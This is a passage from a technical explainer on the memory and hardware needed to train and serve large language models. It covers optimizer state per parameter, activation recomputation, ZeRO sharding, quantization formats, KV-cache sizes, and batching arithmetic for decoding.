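- 4 for a running average of the parameter's recent gradients
- 4 for a running average of the squares of those gradients

OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, therefore takes 3 GB to store in 16 bits but 24 GB to train.

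Adam keeps the averages because the gradient from a single batch is noisy. After each batch it uses the new gradient g to update the two averages, m and v, and then changes the parameter θ. Leaving out some small corrections, the steps are:

- m = β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g
- v = β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²
- θ = θ − η × m / √v

The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and the learning rate η determines the step size. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, reports a β₁ of 0.9, a β₂ of 0.95 and a peak learning rate of 0.00022. With these settings, m mostly reflects about the last ten batches and v about the last twenty.

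The full-precision copy keeps rounding from erasing these small steps. Near 0.1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00049 apart. If Adam added 0.00022 to a BF16 parameter of about 0.1, the result would round back to the old value, and repeating the step would never change the parameter. FP32 numbers near 0.1 are less than a hundred-millionth apart, so the steps add up in the FP32 copy, and the chips make a new 16-bit copy from it after each update.

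By this rule, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB to store and 1,120 GB to train. Training it would fill the memory of 14 H100s.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule applies to the total number of parameters. Each token uses only a few experts, but the millions of tokens in a batch together use practically all of them, and every expert has its own gradients and averages. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters, so its training state is 10.7 TB. Counting only its 37 billion active parameters would give 0.6 TB. Llama 3.1 405B took more than ten times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, but its training state is smaller, at 6.5 TB.

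### Why other sources give different figures

The 16-byte total is still in use, for example in *OmniOpt* (2026), a comparison of optimizers. *OmniOpt* also gives the memory needed for Adam's two averages alone, which is 56 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Other sources give totals of 12, 18 or 20 bytes, mostly because they count different things.

*MegaTrain* (2026) gives a minimum of 12 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for the gradient and 8 for the averages. This excludes the full-precision copy. For 70 billion parameters, the total is 840 GB.

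The higher figures usually come from gradient precision. Developers often split a batch into pieces that the chips process in turn, adding up the gradients. Rounding errors would build up in a 16-bit sum, so many developers keep it in FP32, which adds 2 bytes per parameter. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an NVIDIA paper, lists 810 GB of parameters, 1,620 GB of gradients and 4,860 GB of optimizer values for Llama 3.1 405B. These total 7,290 GB, or 18 bytes per parameter. A figure of 20 can come from adding a temporary buffer to the original 16. Rajbhandari and colleagues note that software may gather all the gradients into one FP32 block when chips combine them, which takes another 4 bytes per parameter, or 6 GB for GPT-2.

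Some sources count the 16 bytes per parameter differently. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts 4 bytes each for the parameter, the gradient and the two averages, with no separate 16-bit copy of the parameter. Switching to 16-bit gradients would lower this total to 14 bytes, but not the original rule's total, which already assumes them.

Developers can also store the averages in fewer bits. NVIDIA's Megatron Core software can keep them in BF16, which saves 4 bytes per parameter, and convert them to FP32 only while it calculates the update. The 8-bit optimizers cut the averages from 8 bytes to 2. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues use 8-bit averages and also store each parameter more compactly. An FP32 copy mostly repeats the BF16 one, so they store the BF16 number and a one-byte correction, which takes 3 bytes instead of 6. With 16-bit gradients, the total is 7 bytes.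 Gradient release, in which the chips apply each gradient as soon as they calculate it and then delete it, reduces the total to 5 bytes. It does not work if the developer adds up gradients over several pieces of a batch.

In tests that included fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, these savings did not measurably harm the models. Before rounding the averages to 8 bits, the software reshapes them with a simple formula so that they spread more evenly over the available values. Without this step, training diverged. The shorter formats also shrink the checkpoints that developers save in case of a failure. A standard Adam checkpoint, which omits gradients and the 16-bit copy, takes 12 bytes per parameter, and the compressed version takes 5.

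Some developers have replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer from 2024 that keeps only one average per parameter. In place of the second average, it adjusts the update of each matrix as a whole. This saves 4 bytes per parameter in FP32, which lowers the rule's 16 bytes to 12. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek added large lookup tables to the model and found that using Adam on them would have raised optimizer memory substantially, so it used another method that needs only one average. *BitSparse* (2026) reaches 4 bytes per parameter by combining Muon with gradient release and storing both the parameters and the average in BF16.

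Training in FP8 saves less memory than its name suggests. The chips multiply 8-bit numbers, but developers usually keep the gradients and the main copy of the parameters in longer formats. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 in MXFP8 but kept the main parameters and gradients in FP32 and the optimizer's averages in BF16. With the 8-bit working copy, that comes to 13 bytes per parameter. DeepSeek-V3's developers used the same formats for the main parameters, gradients and averages, according to *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025). Switching from FP8 to FP4 and keeping everything else the same would shrink the working copy by less than half a byte per parameter.

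Some schemes save more memory, but they are used mainly in research. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* describes one that takes 6 bytes per parameter, with 2 for the main copy, 1 for the gradient and 3 for the averages. *M+Adam* (2026) presents an optimizer that can work with an 8-bit main copy but needs a third average to do so, for a total of 9 bytes. The same paper lists an 8-byte version of Adam that drops the FP32 copy and relies on random rounding. In the example above, the parameter near 0.1 would move to the next BF16 value about 45% of the time and otherwise stay the same, so on average it moves by the right amount.

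| Method | Working copy | Gradient | Full-precision copy | Averages | Total bytes | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, original rule | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Adam, FP32 gradients | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 18 | 1,260 GB |
| Adam, FP32 gradients and BF16 averages | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 980 GB |
| The same in FP8 training | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 910 GB |
| Muon, FP32 average | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 840 GB |
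| Adam, 8-bit averages | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 700 GB |
| Adam, 8-bit averages and one-byte correction | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 490 GB |
| Muon, all BF16, gradient release | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 280 GB |

For a recent frontier model, 12 to 18 bytes per parameter is a reasonable range if the developer has published nothing about its number formats. The lowest figures mostly matter to people who fine-tune models on a few chips.

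### Fine-tuning with small added matrices

Fine-tuning every parameter of a model needs the same training state as pretraining it. Many developers avoid this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, for example, the developer adds one matrix of 8,192 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,192. Their product has the same shape as the original matrix and acts as a correction to it. The two added matrices have 262,000 parameters in total, or 0.4% of the original's 67 million.

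Only the added matrices need gradients, full-precision copies and averages. If they amount to 0.4% of a 70-billion-parameter model, that is 280 million parameters, and the memory needed is:

- original parameters in BF16: 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB
- added parameters with their training state: 280 million × 16 bytes = 4.5 GB

The total of about 145 GB is roughly an eighth of what full fine-tuning needs. QLoRA also stores the frozen parameters in 4 bits, which reduces their memory to 35 GB and the total to about 40 GB. Both totals exclude activations, whose memory shrinks much less because the backward pass still has to go through the whole model.

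LoRA also saves some arithmetic. The backward pass does not calculate how the error depends on the frozen parameters, so training takes about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. However, LoRA does not train the model the way full fine-tuning does. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues say that such methods "fundamentally alter the training dynamics", and present their own compression as a way to save memory without that change.

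Reinforcement learning can need more memory than ordinary fine-tuning. A frozen reference model in BF16 adds 2 bytes per parameter, and the chips that generate rollouts need their own copies of the model. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on post-training software, describes a run on 64 GB300s that trained GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion total parameters. Half of the chips trained the model in BF16, and the other half generated rollouts from eight FP8 copies, each spread over four chips.

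### Activations and recomputation

When Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with standard Adam, memory use peaked at 188 GB (175 GiB). The 16-byte rule gives only 128 GB. Most of the difference is probably activations, the stored results of the forward pass. Activations grow with the amount of text processed at once, so a fixed number of bytes per parameter can't account for them.

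Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked out a formula for a standard dense model with 16-bit activations:

bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

Here s is the length of each text in tokens, b the number of texts processed at once, h the model's width and a the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compare tokens in their own way. The 34 consists of 11 for attention, 19 for the feed-forward block that follows it and 4 for two rescaling steps. The last term comes from the s × s table of token pairs in each attention head, so it grows with the square of the text length.

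For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, 96 layers, 96 heads, a width of 12,288 and texts of 2,048 tokens, a single text needs:

- s × b × h = 2,048 × 1 × 12,288 = 25.2 million
- 34 + 5 × 96 × 2,048 / 12,288 = 34 + 80 = 114
- 25.2 million × 114 = 2.87 GB per layer
- 2.87 GB × 96 layers = 275 GB

Developers can reduce this memory use by recomputing activations instead of storing them. With full recomputation, the chips keep only the input to each layer, at 2 bytes per number. Korthikanti and colleagues proposed a selective version that discards only the attention tables and the values derived from them, because these take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recreate.

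| What the chips keep for GPT-3 | Bytes per layer | All 96 layers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 114 × s × b × h | 275 GB | none |
| Everything except the attention tables | 34 × s × b × h | 82 GB | 2.7% more operations |
| Only the input to each layer | 2 × s × b × h | 4.8 GB | 30–40% more time |

Full recomputation adds a third to the number of operations, but it increased the running time by 39% in a test on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. The increase was larger than a third because the layer's normal backward pass overlapped some communication with arithmetic. Selective recomputation increased the running time by 7% in the same test.

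Current attention software no longer stores the full tables, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the text length, as *BitSparse* notes. Some published figures still include them. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* lists 5,575 GB of activations for Llama 3.1 405B on a text of 8,192 tokens. The formula gives 5,987 GB, which is 5,575 GiB, so NVIDIA appears to have used the formula and mislabelled the unit. The attention tables make up 90% of the activations. Without them, the activations take about 575 GB, and total training memory, including 7,290 GB of training state, falls from 12.9 TB to 7.9 TB. The factor of 34 is also only approximate for current models, which mostly use a different feed-forward design and leave out some steps that GPT-3 had.

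Activations are still the largest item for some mixture-of-experts models, because each token passes through several experts and each expert produces its own intermediate results. NVIDIA's paper gives the memory per chip for training DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 on 256 GPUs:

| Component | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| 16-bit parameters and gradients | 36.4 GB |
| Full-precision parameters and averages | 32.1 GB |
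| Activations | 131.0 GB |
| Total | 199.5 GB |

This is two and a half times the memory of an H100. NVIDIA reduces the memory used by activations in several ways. The router gives each chosen expert a weight, and multiplying by that weight earlier in the calculation saves 26.3 GB with no overhead, because the chips no longer have to store each expert's output. Recomputing selected steps that need little computation saves 42.4 GB and adds less than 5% to the computation. FP8 training saves only about 16 GB, because 32 GB of the activations can safely use the shorter format and the rest can't. If these savings add up fully, the total falls to about 115 GB, which fits on a GB200 but not an H100.

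Developers can also move activations to the memory of the server's ordinary processors (CPUs) and fetch them back for the backward pass. In NVIDIA's test on the full DeepSeek-V3, this cut memory use from 169 to 151 GB and slowed training by 1.6%. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a single run that used all of these methods, on a model with 1.04 trillion total parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot recomputed the steps that took little compute, stored some activations in FP8 and moved the rest to CPU memory.

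Recomputing more than necessary can even speed up training. SK Telecom used selective recomputation for its earlier model but switched to full recomputation for A.X K2. This freed enough memory for each chip to process four texts at once. Chips work more efficiently on larger batches, and in SK Telecom's tests this saved more time than the extra forward pass took. Outsiders therefore can't infer that a developer's chips were short of memory just because it used full recomputation.

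The 16-byte rule also leaves out temporary buffers and memory lost to fragmentation. Each training step allocates and releases many blocks of different sizes, which can leave the free memory scattered in pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs run out of memory with more than 30% still free.

### Dividing the training state among chips

The simplest way to train on many chips is data parallelism, in which each chip holds the whole model and processes different text. After each batch, the chips average their gradients and all make the same update. This wastes memory, since every chip stores an identical training state. Rajbhandari and colleagues designed ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) to remove the duplicates in three stages. With N parameters and d chips, the memory per chip in bytes is:

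- stage 1, dividing the full-precision copy and the averages: 4N + 12N/d
- stage 2, dividing the gradients as well: 2N + 14N/d
- stage 3, dividing the 16-bit parameters too: 16N/d

In stage 1, each chip updates only its own share of the parameters and sends the results to the others. In stage 2, it also keeps averaged gradients only for that share. In stage 3, it fetches each layer's parameters from the other chips just before using them and deletes them afterwards. The first two stages need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, while the third needs 50% more.

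The paper's example is a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips:

| Method | Memory per chip |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 120 GB |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 31.4 GB |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 16.6 GB |
| ZeRO stage 3 | 1.9 GB |

The formulas change with the number of bytes per parameter. With FP32 gradients, stage 1 takes 6N + 12N/d bytes, and storing the optimizer's averages in BF16 lowers this to 6N + 8N/d. NVIDIA's figures for DeepSeek-V3 match the 12N/d term. NVIDIA counts 685 billion parameters, including an extra module for predicting further tokens, which gives 12 × 685 billion / 256 = 32.1 GB, the same amount as in the table above.

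Muon complicates this division because it needs the whole gradient matrix to compute an update, whereas Adam can treat each parameter separately. DeepSeek solved this by assigning whole matrices to chips and padding the smaller shares to equal size, which typically wasted less than 10% of the memory involved (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

ZeRO stages 1 and 2 are not enough for the largest models, since each chip still needs at least 2 bytes for every parameter, or 810 GB for Llama 3.1 405B. Developers also split the model's matrices (tensor parallelism), its layers (pipeline parallelism) or its experts (expert parallelism) among chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism, which left each chip with about 3.2 billion parameters. If Meta used FP32 gradients and ZeRO stage 1 across its 128 copies of the model, the training state took about 19 GB per chip.

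Each of these splits leaves some of the memory undivided. Expert parallelism does not divide the attention layers, so in NVIDIA's example every chip in a group of 64 stores a copy of the attention parameters for the group's layers. This is probably the main reason the 16-bit parameters and FP32 gradients take 36.4 GB per chip instead of the 16 GB an even split would take. Pipeline parallelism divides the parameters but does not reduce peak activation memory per chip. To keep all the groups busy, the first group has to start several pieces of the batch before the first piece returns for its backward pass. With p groups, it holds the activations of p pieces for 1/p of the layers, which take as much memory as the activations of one piece for the whole model.

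For example, if GPT-3 is trained on 64 A100s with 8-way tensor and 8-way pipeline parallelism, the training state takes 2,800 / 64 = 44 GB per chip. Parallelism divides the 275 GB of activations by at most 8, not 64, and the pipeline schedule that Korthikanti and colleagues used adds 29%, so the activations also take 44 GB per chip. The total of 88 GB exceeds the chip's 80 GB of memory. Selective recomputation reduces the activations to 13 GB and the total to 57 GB.

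Developers disagree about how much memory to use to keep chips busy. DeepSeek designed a pipeline schedule that keeps two copies of the parameters on the chips, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the extra memory as minor because the experts are spread over 64 chips. Moonshot rejected the same schedule for Kimi K2 because it found that storing parameters and gradients twice would add too much overhead for a model with more than a trillion parameters.

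### The minimum number of chips

The minimum number of chips needed to hold the training state is the size of that state divided by the memory of one chip. For models with published figures, developers used many times this number.

| Model | Training state at 16 bytes | Memory per chip | Minimum number of chips | Chips used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 TB | 80 GB | 81 | up to 16,384 |
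| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.7 TB | 80 GB | 135 | 2,048 |
| Beam | 8.0 TB | 288 GB | 28 | 6,144 |

The practical minimum is higher because activations and buffers also need room, and because the model has to divide evenly across the chips. By the rule, a 70-billion-parameter model fits on 14 chips of 80 GB, but Apertus 70B needed at least 32. Moonshot can train Kimi K2 on any multiple of 256 H800s. On 256 chips, the BF16 parameters and FP32 gradients take about 6 TB, or 24 GB per chip. All states together take about 30 GB per chip, which leaves the rest of each chip's 80 GB for activations. When Moonshot uses only 256 chips, it can move some of the optimizer values to CPU memory. Each 8-chip server has 2 TB of CPU memory.

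Using CPU memory can lower the minimum much further. *MegaTrain* describes training models with more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU. Even at 12 bytes per parameter, the training state of such a model takes more than 1.2 TB, several times the memory of any GPU, so most of it has to stay outside GPU memory.

The GLM-5.2 run is a rare case close to the memory limit. Its 32 training chips have 9.2 TB of memory in total, while 744 billion parameters at 16 bytes each would need 11.9 TB. The developers must have used fewer bytes per parameter or moved part of the training state off the chips. *Miles v0.1* states that memory rather than speed determined how the developers split the model. But this was a reinforcement learning run with 64 rollouts per batch, which is far less work than pretraining.

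Pretraining uses many more chips than its memory needs require because developers want it to finish within months. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated in 2019 that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 of the 16 GB GPUs then available, but that training it could take more than a year.

The number of chips in a pretraining run is therefore a poor guide to the size of the model. If the 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra are GB200s, they have 18.6 million GB of memory, enough for the training state of a model with more than 1,000 trillion parameters. That is about a thousand times as many parameters as Kimi K2 has, so this upper limit is too high to help estimate Astra's size.

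## Why one running copy needs far less hardware than training

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, but a single server with eight H100s can run the finished model. In FP8 its parameters take 405 GB, and the eight chips have 640 GB of memory. Training on those eight chips would have been hopeless, even if the training state had somehow fitted. At 40% utilization:

- 8 chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 = 3.16 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
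- 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP / 3.16 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 1.2 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 380 years

Training needs more memory per parameter and more operations per token than running one copy, and it has to process more tokens by a deadline. The table adds these differences one at a time to get from eight chips to 16,384.

| What the chips have to do | H100s | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hold and run one copy in FP8 | 8 | |
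| Hold the training state, at 16 bytes per parameter | 81 | 10 times |
| Run 15.6 trillion tokens forward through the model in Meta's time | about 5,500 | 67 times |
| Do the backward passes as well | 16,384 | 3 times |

The difference in hardware comes mostly from the number of tokens. Meta's training run lasted about 78 days, and the cluster processed about 2.3 million tokens per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the slowest speed that users find acceptable at roughly 35 tokens per second. At that speed, a copy answering one person would need 14,000 years to write as much text as the model was trained on.

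### Bytes per parameter in a running model

A running model needs no gradients, optimizer averages or full-precision copy. Its parameters take up their number multiplied by the bytes in the chosen format:

| Format | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4 | 280 GB | 1,620 GB | 2,684 GB | 4,000 GB |
| BF16 | 2 | 140 GB | 810 GB | 1,342 GB | 2,000 GB |
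| FP8 | 1 | 70 GB | 405 GB | 671 GB | 1,000 GB |
| FP4 or INT4 | 0.5 | 35 GB | 203 GB | 336 GB | 500 GB |

In BF16, Llama 3.1 405B would not fit in the memory of one server of eight H100s and would need two. For mixture-of-experts models, the memory needed depends on the total number of parameters, not just those active for each token.

Converting a trained model to a shorter format is called quantization. INT4, for example, has 16 possible values, the whole numbers from −8 to 7. As in NVFP4, each small block of parameters shares a scaling factor. If the largest parameter in a block is 0.14, the factor is 0.14 / 7 = 0.02. A parameter of 0.053 then becomes 2.65, which rounds to 3, and the chip later converts it back to 0.06. Each result in the model adds up thousands of products, so many of these rounding errors cancel. Blocks have to be small because one unusually large parameter makes the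 rounding coarser for the rest of its block. If the largest were 1.4, the factor would be 0.2 and the 0.053 would round to zero.

Such coarse steps would erase Adam's small changes in ordinary training, but a running model never changes its parameters.

Some developers now release their models in 4-bit form. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, mostly in MXFP4, and takes a little over 60 GB, so it fits on one H100. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and uses INT4. It takes about 550 to 600 GB, more than the 500 GB Epoch AI counts, because Moonshot kept everything except the experts in BF16. Moonshot also rounded the parameters during the last part of training, which lets a model adapt to the rounding errors. A model quantized only after training can't adapt this way, so its developers have to accept any loss of quality.

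The rules of MLPerf's inference tests limit that loss. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of benchmark results, lists the accuracy that each entry has to reach. For DeepSeek-R1, this is 99% of the model's score in FP16, a 16-bit format. That score is 81.9% correct answers, so the minimum is about 81.1%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the answers must also stay within 10% of their normal length, so an entrant can't gain speed with a model that stops early. Entrants choose their own number format, so the rule limits the loss on these tests but doesn't measure the loss from 4-bit storage. An average over a whole test can also hide larger losses on the hardest questions.

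Number formats are unlikely to get much shorter, because developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little or no room left, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Shorter formats save memory even on chips that can't do arithmetic in them. An H100, for example, has no 4-bit arithmetic, so software has to expand 4-bit parameters to a longer format before multiplying. The chip reads fewer bytes, but its arithmetic is no faster.

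### The KV cache

A running model also needs memory for each conversation. In every layer, attention calculates two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the key to determine how relevant the earlier token is and takes information from the value. The chips store both in the KV cache. Without it, they would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

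For a model with standard attention, the size is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 126 layers, eight key-value heads and a width of 16,384 divided among 128 attention heads, or 128 numbers per head. BF16 uses two bytes per number, so storing the key and the value for each token takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 0.5 MB. The first 2 in that product counts the key and the value, and the last counts the bytes. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes 66 GB, most of an H100's memory.

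The keys and values stored for one full-length context in Llama 3.1 405B would take over a terabyte if Meta had not made each group of 16 attention heads share one key and one value, a method called grouped-query attention. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one list of 576 numbers. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, about a seventh as much as in Llama 3.1 405B.

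| Model | Cache format | KV cache per token | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BF16 | 131 KB | 17 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BF16 | 328 KB | 42 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | BF16 | 516 KB | 66 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | BF16 | 70 KB | 9 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | FP8 | 35 KB | 4.5 GB |

For a small model, the cache can take more memory than the model's weights. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take 8 GB in FP8, and the cache for one long conversation takes 16 GB.

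On eight H100s, Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 leaves 235 GB free for the cache, enough for three conversations of 128,000 tokens or 56 of 8,000. With DeepSeek's compression, the same space would hold 26 of the long ones. Storing the cache in 8 bits doubles these numbers. Zhao and colleagues mention the option of keeping only the most recent tokens, but this makes a model worse at reasoning over long texts.

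### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt and fills the KV cache. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the chips process them together and use each parameter thousands of times after reading it from memory once. In the second, called decoding, the model writes the answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips read the whole model from memory again for every token.

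Arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill. Processing an 8,000-token prompt with Llama 3.1 405B takes 2 × 405 billion × 8,000 = 6.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak FP8 speed do this in about one second.

Memory bandwidth limits decoding. For one user, each new token takes:

- reading the parameters: 405 GB / (8 × 3.35 TB/s) = 15 milliseconds
- arithmetic: 2 × 405 billion / (8 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) = 0.05 milliseconds

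The chips spend almost 300 times as long reading from memory as they would need for the arithmetic. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes at least 15 seconds, while processing the 8,000-token prompt took one second.

Real decoding is slower still. Epoch AI fitted its model of decoding speed to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on NVIDIA chips and found that the chips reached about 30% of their listed memory bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The 30% figure also accounts for time spent sending data between chips. If Llama on eight H100s had the same bandwidth share and delay, each token would take 55 milliseconds and the user would get about 18 tokens per second.

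Mixture-of-experts models have an advantage because the chips only need to read the experts that each token uses. For a single user of DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, that is about 37 GB per token instead of 671 GB. Ordinary computer memory is fast enough to generate text this way at a modest speed. Zhao and colleagues report that the KTransformers software runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics card. DeepSeek-V2, which activates 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters, reaches a similar speed on personal computers with AI chips. Dense models of comparable ability, with around 70 billion parameters, usually generate fewer than ten tokens per second on similar hardware.

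Many requests need little prefill because the chips have already processed most of the text. A programming agent, for example, sends its whole history again with each new step. If the provider has kept the KV cache, the model only has to process what is new. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a SemiAnalysis benchmark based on such work, reports that over 95% of input is found in the cache. It also reports that long tasks with many steps now make up most commercial traffic. Providers use extra memory to keep these caches between steps, which reduces the arithmetic needed.

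### How many users keep the chips busy

Providers make decoding cheaper by serving many users at once. The chips read each parameter from memory and use it for every user's next token before going on to the next parameter. The reading time stays the same as users are added, while the arithmetic grows in proportion. With N parameters of b bytes, a batch of B users, and a chip with F operations and W bytes per second, the two times are equal when:

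N × b / W = B × 2 × N / F, so B = b × F / (2 × W)

For an H100 in FP8, the required batch size is B = 1.979 × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 295. This doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of chips. BF16 gives the same answer, because both the bytes per parameter and the time per operation double. On Rubin in FP8, the required batch size is about 456.

In theory, eight H100s could generate 66 tokens per second for one user, or 19,500 per second for 295 users at once, with each user still getting 66. Serving only one user therefore costs the provider nearly 300 times as much per token as serving 295.

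The KV cache prevents Llama from getting close to this. Users share the parameters but not the caches, so each additional user gives the chips more to read. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, the balance moves up to about 470 users, whose caches would need slightly more than the 235 GB available. Beyond about 2,700 tokens, reading a user's cache takes longer than the arithmetic for that user's next token. Decoding is then limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size. With 56 users at 8,000 tokens each, the most that fit with a BF16 cache, the calculation runs:

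- reading: (405 GB + 56 × 4.1 GB) / 26.8 TB/s = 24 milliseconds per token
- arithmetic: 56 × 0.05 = 2.9 milliseconds
- total speed: 56 / 0.024 = about 2,400 tokens per second

That is an eighth of the theoretical 19,500, and the arithmetic circuits are idle nearly 90% of the time.

Expert routing also raises the batch size needed. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 routed experts per layer. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of 32 tokens uses 64% of the experts and a batch of 100 uses 96%, so at larger batch sizes the chips read nearly all of the model's 671 billion parameters at each step. But they still do arithmetic with only 37 billion parameters per token. The batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters therefore rises by a factor of 671 / 37, to about 5,300 users on H100s, before counting any caches.

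Providers can put the idle arithmetic to use by doing prefill for new requests while decoding for others, which is called chunked prefill. Epoch AI worked this out for Kimi K2.6 in 4-bit form on a rack of 72 GB200s, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. For a batch of B users:

- reading the parameters 1,000 times, at 500 GB each: 868 milliseconds
- reading the caches: 0.5 × B milliseconds
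- arithmetic for prefill and decoding together: 1.5 × B milliseconds

Reading from memory and arithmetic take equally long at about 870 users. Beyond that point, larger batches make everyone wait longer without raising throughput. The article gives 0.3 milliseconds per user for the decoding arithmetic in one place but uses 0.5 in the total. The lower figure fits the model's dimensions better and would raise the balance point to about 1,090 users. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI's balance point falls to 130 users, because the attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the prompt length. Longer conversations raise the balance point by adding memory reads to decoding and lower it by adding arithmetic to prefill, so the best batch size depends on how much prefill runs on the same chips.

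Speculative decoding reduces how often the chips read the parameters per token. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, the main model checks them all in one pass, and each correct prediction saves a pass. Epoch AI estimates that good versions triple decoding speed at a fixed batch size and raise total output, including prefill, by 1.6 to 2 times. Checking several tokens per user also adds arithmetic, so fewer users are needed to balance arithmetic with memory reading. If an H100 checks four tokens at a time, it reaches that balance with about 74 users instead of 295.

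After adjusting for the inefficiencies it measured, Epoch AI expects about 400,000 output tokens per second from the whole rack. That is plausible because NVIDIA lists 486,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on the same type of rack, though the two models and the request lengths differ.

### Why providers spread one copy over dozens of chips

Eight chips may be enough for one copy, but many providers use far more, partly for speed. Each chip reads only its own share of the parameters, and all the chips read at the same time. On eight B200s, DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 takes up 84 GB per chip, which takes 10.5 milliseconds to read. On 72, it takes up 9 GB per chip, which takes 1.2 milliseconds. Suppose each user expects 50 tokens per second, or one every 20 milliseconds. Each chip then has 18.8 milliseconds per token left for reading caches when there are 72 chips, compared with 9.5 when there are eight, so it can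 serve about twice as many users.

Sharing one copy across a rack also frees memory. Nine copies of Kimi K2.6, each on eight GB200s, would take 4.5 TB of the rack's 13.4 TB, leaving 8.9 TB for conversations. A single copy takes 0.5 TB and leaves 12.9 TB. It also brings all the users' tokens together, so each expert gets a larger batch.

Whether this works depends on the links that carry tokens between experts. Zhao and colleagues calculated the limit for DeepSeek-V3 with one expert per chip and 32 tokens per chip at a time:

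- data per transfer: 3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers = 6 MB
- over a network at 50 GB/s: 121 microseconds
- twice per layer for 61 layers: 14.8 milliseconds, or 67 tokens per second

Of the 3 bytes, one is for sending a number to the expert in FP8 and two are for returning the result in BF16. At NVLink's 900 GB/s, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. Nobody has reached this limit, and in long conversations attention usually takes more time than the transfers.

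Measurements disagree about how much the larger group helps. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), from a venture capital firm, cites SemiAnalysis tests in which a B200 serving DeepSeek-R1 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. NVIDIA's MLPerf results show almost no such gain:

| System | DeepSeek-R1, tokens per second per chip | Llama 3.1 405B, tokens per second per chip |
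|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s in one server | 8,791 | 246 |
| GB300s in racks of 72 | 8,661 | 271 |
| 72 GB200s in one rack | 6,752 | 215 |

The likely explanation is response time. NVIDIA's table lists no limit on it, and a server that is allowed to answer slowly can collect very large batches, so that each read of the parameters serves many users. When users expect quick answers, the small server has to use small batches and loses most of its output. The large group is therefore useful mainly for giving quick answers at low cost.

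The MLPerf results also show that a model's total size is a poor guide to the compute needed to run it. DeepSeek-R1 has 1.7 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but ran 36 times as fast on the same eight B300s. DeepSeek-R1 activates an eleventh as many parameters per token and has a much smaller cache. The tests also differ, since Llama's includes long documents.

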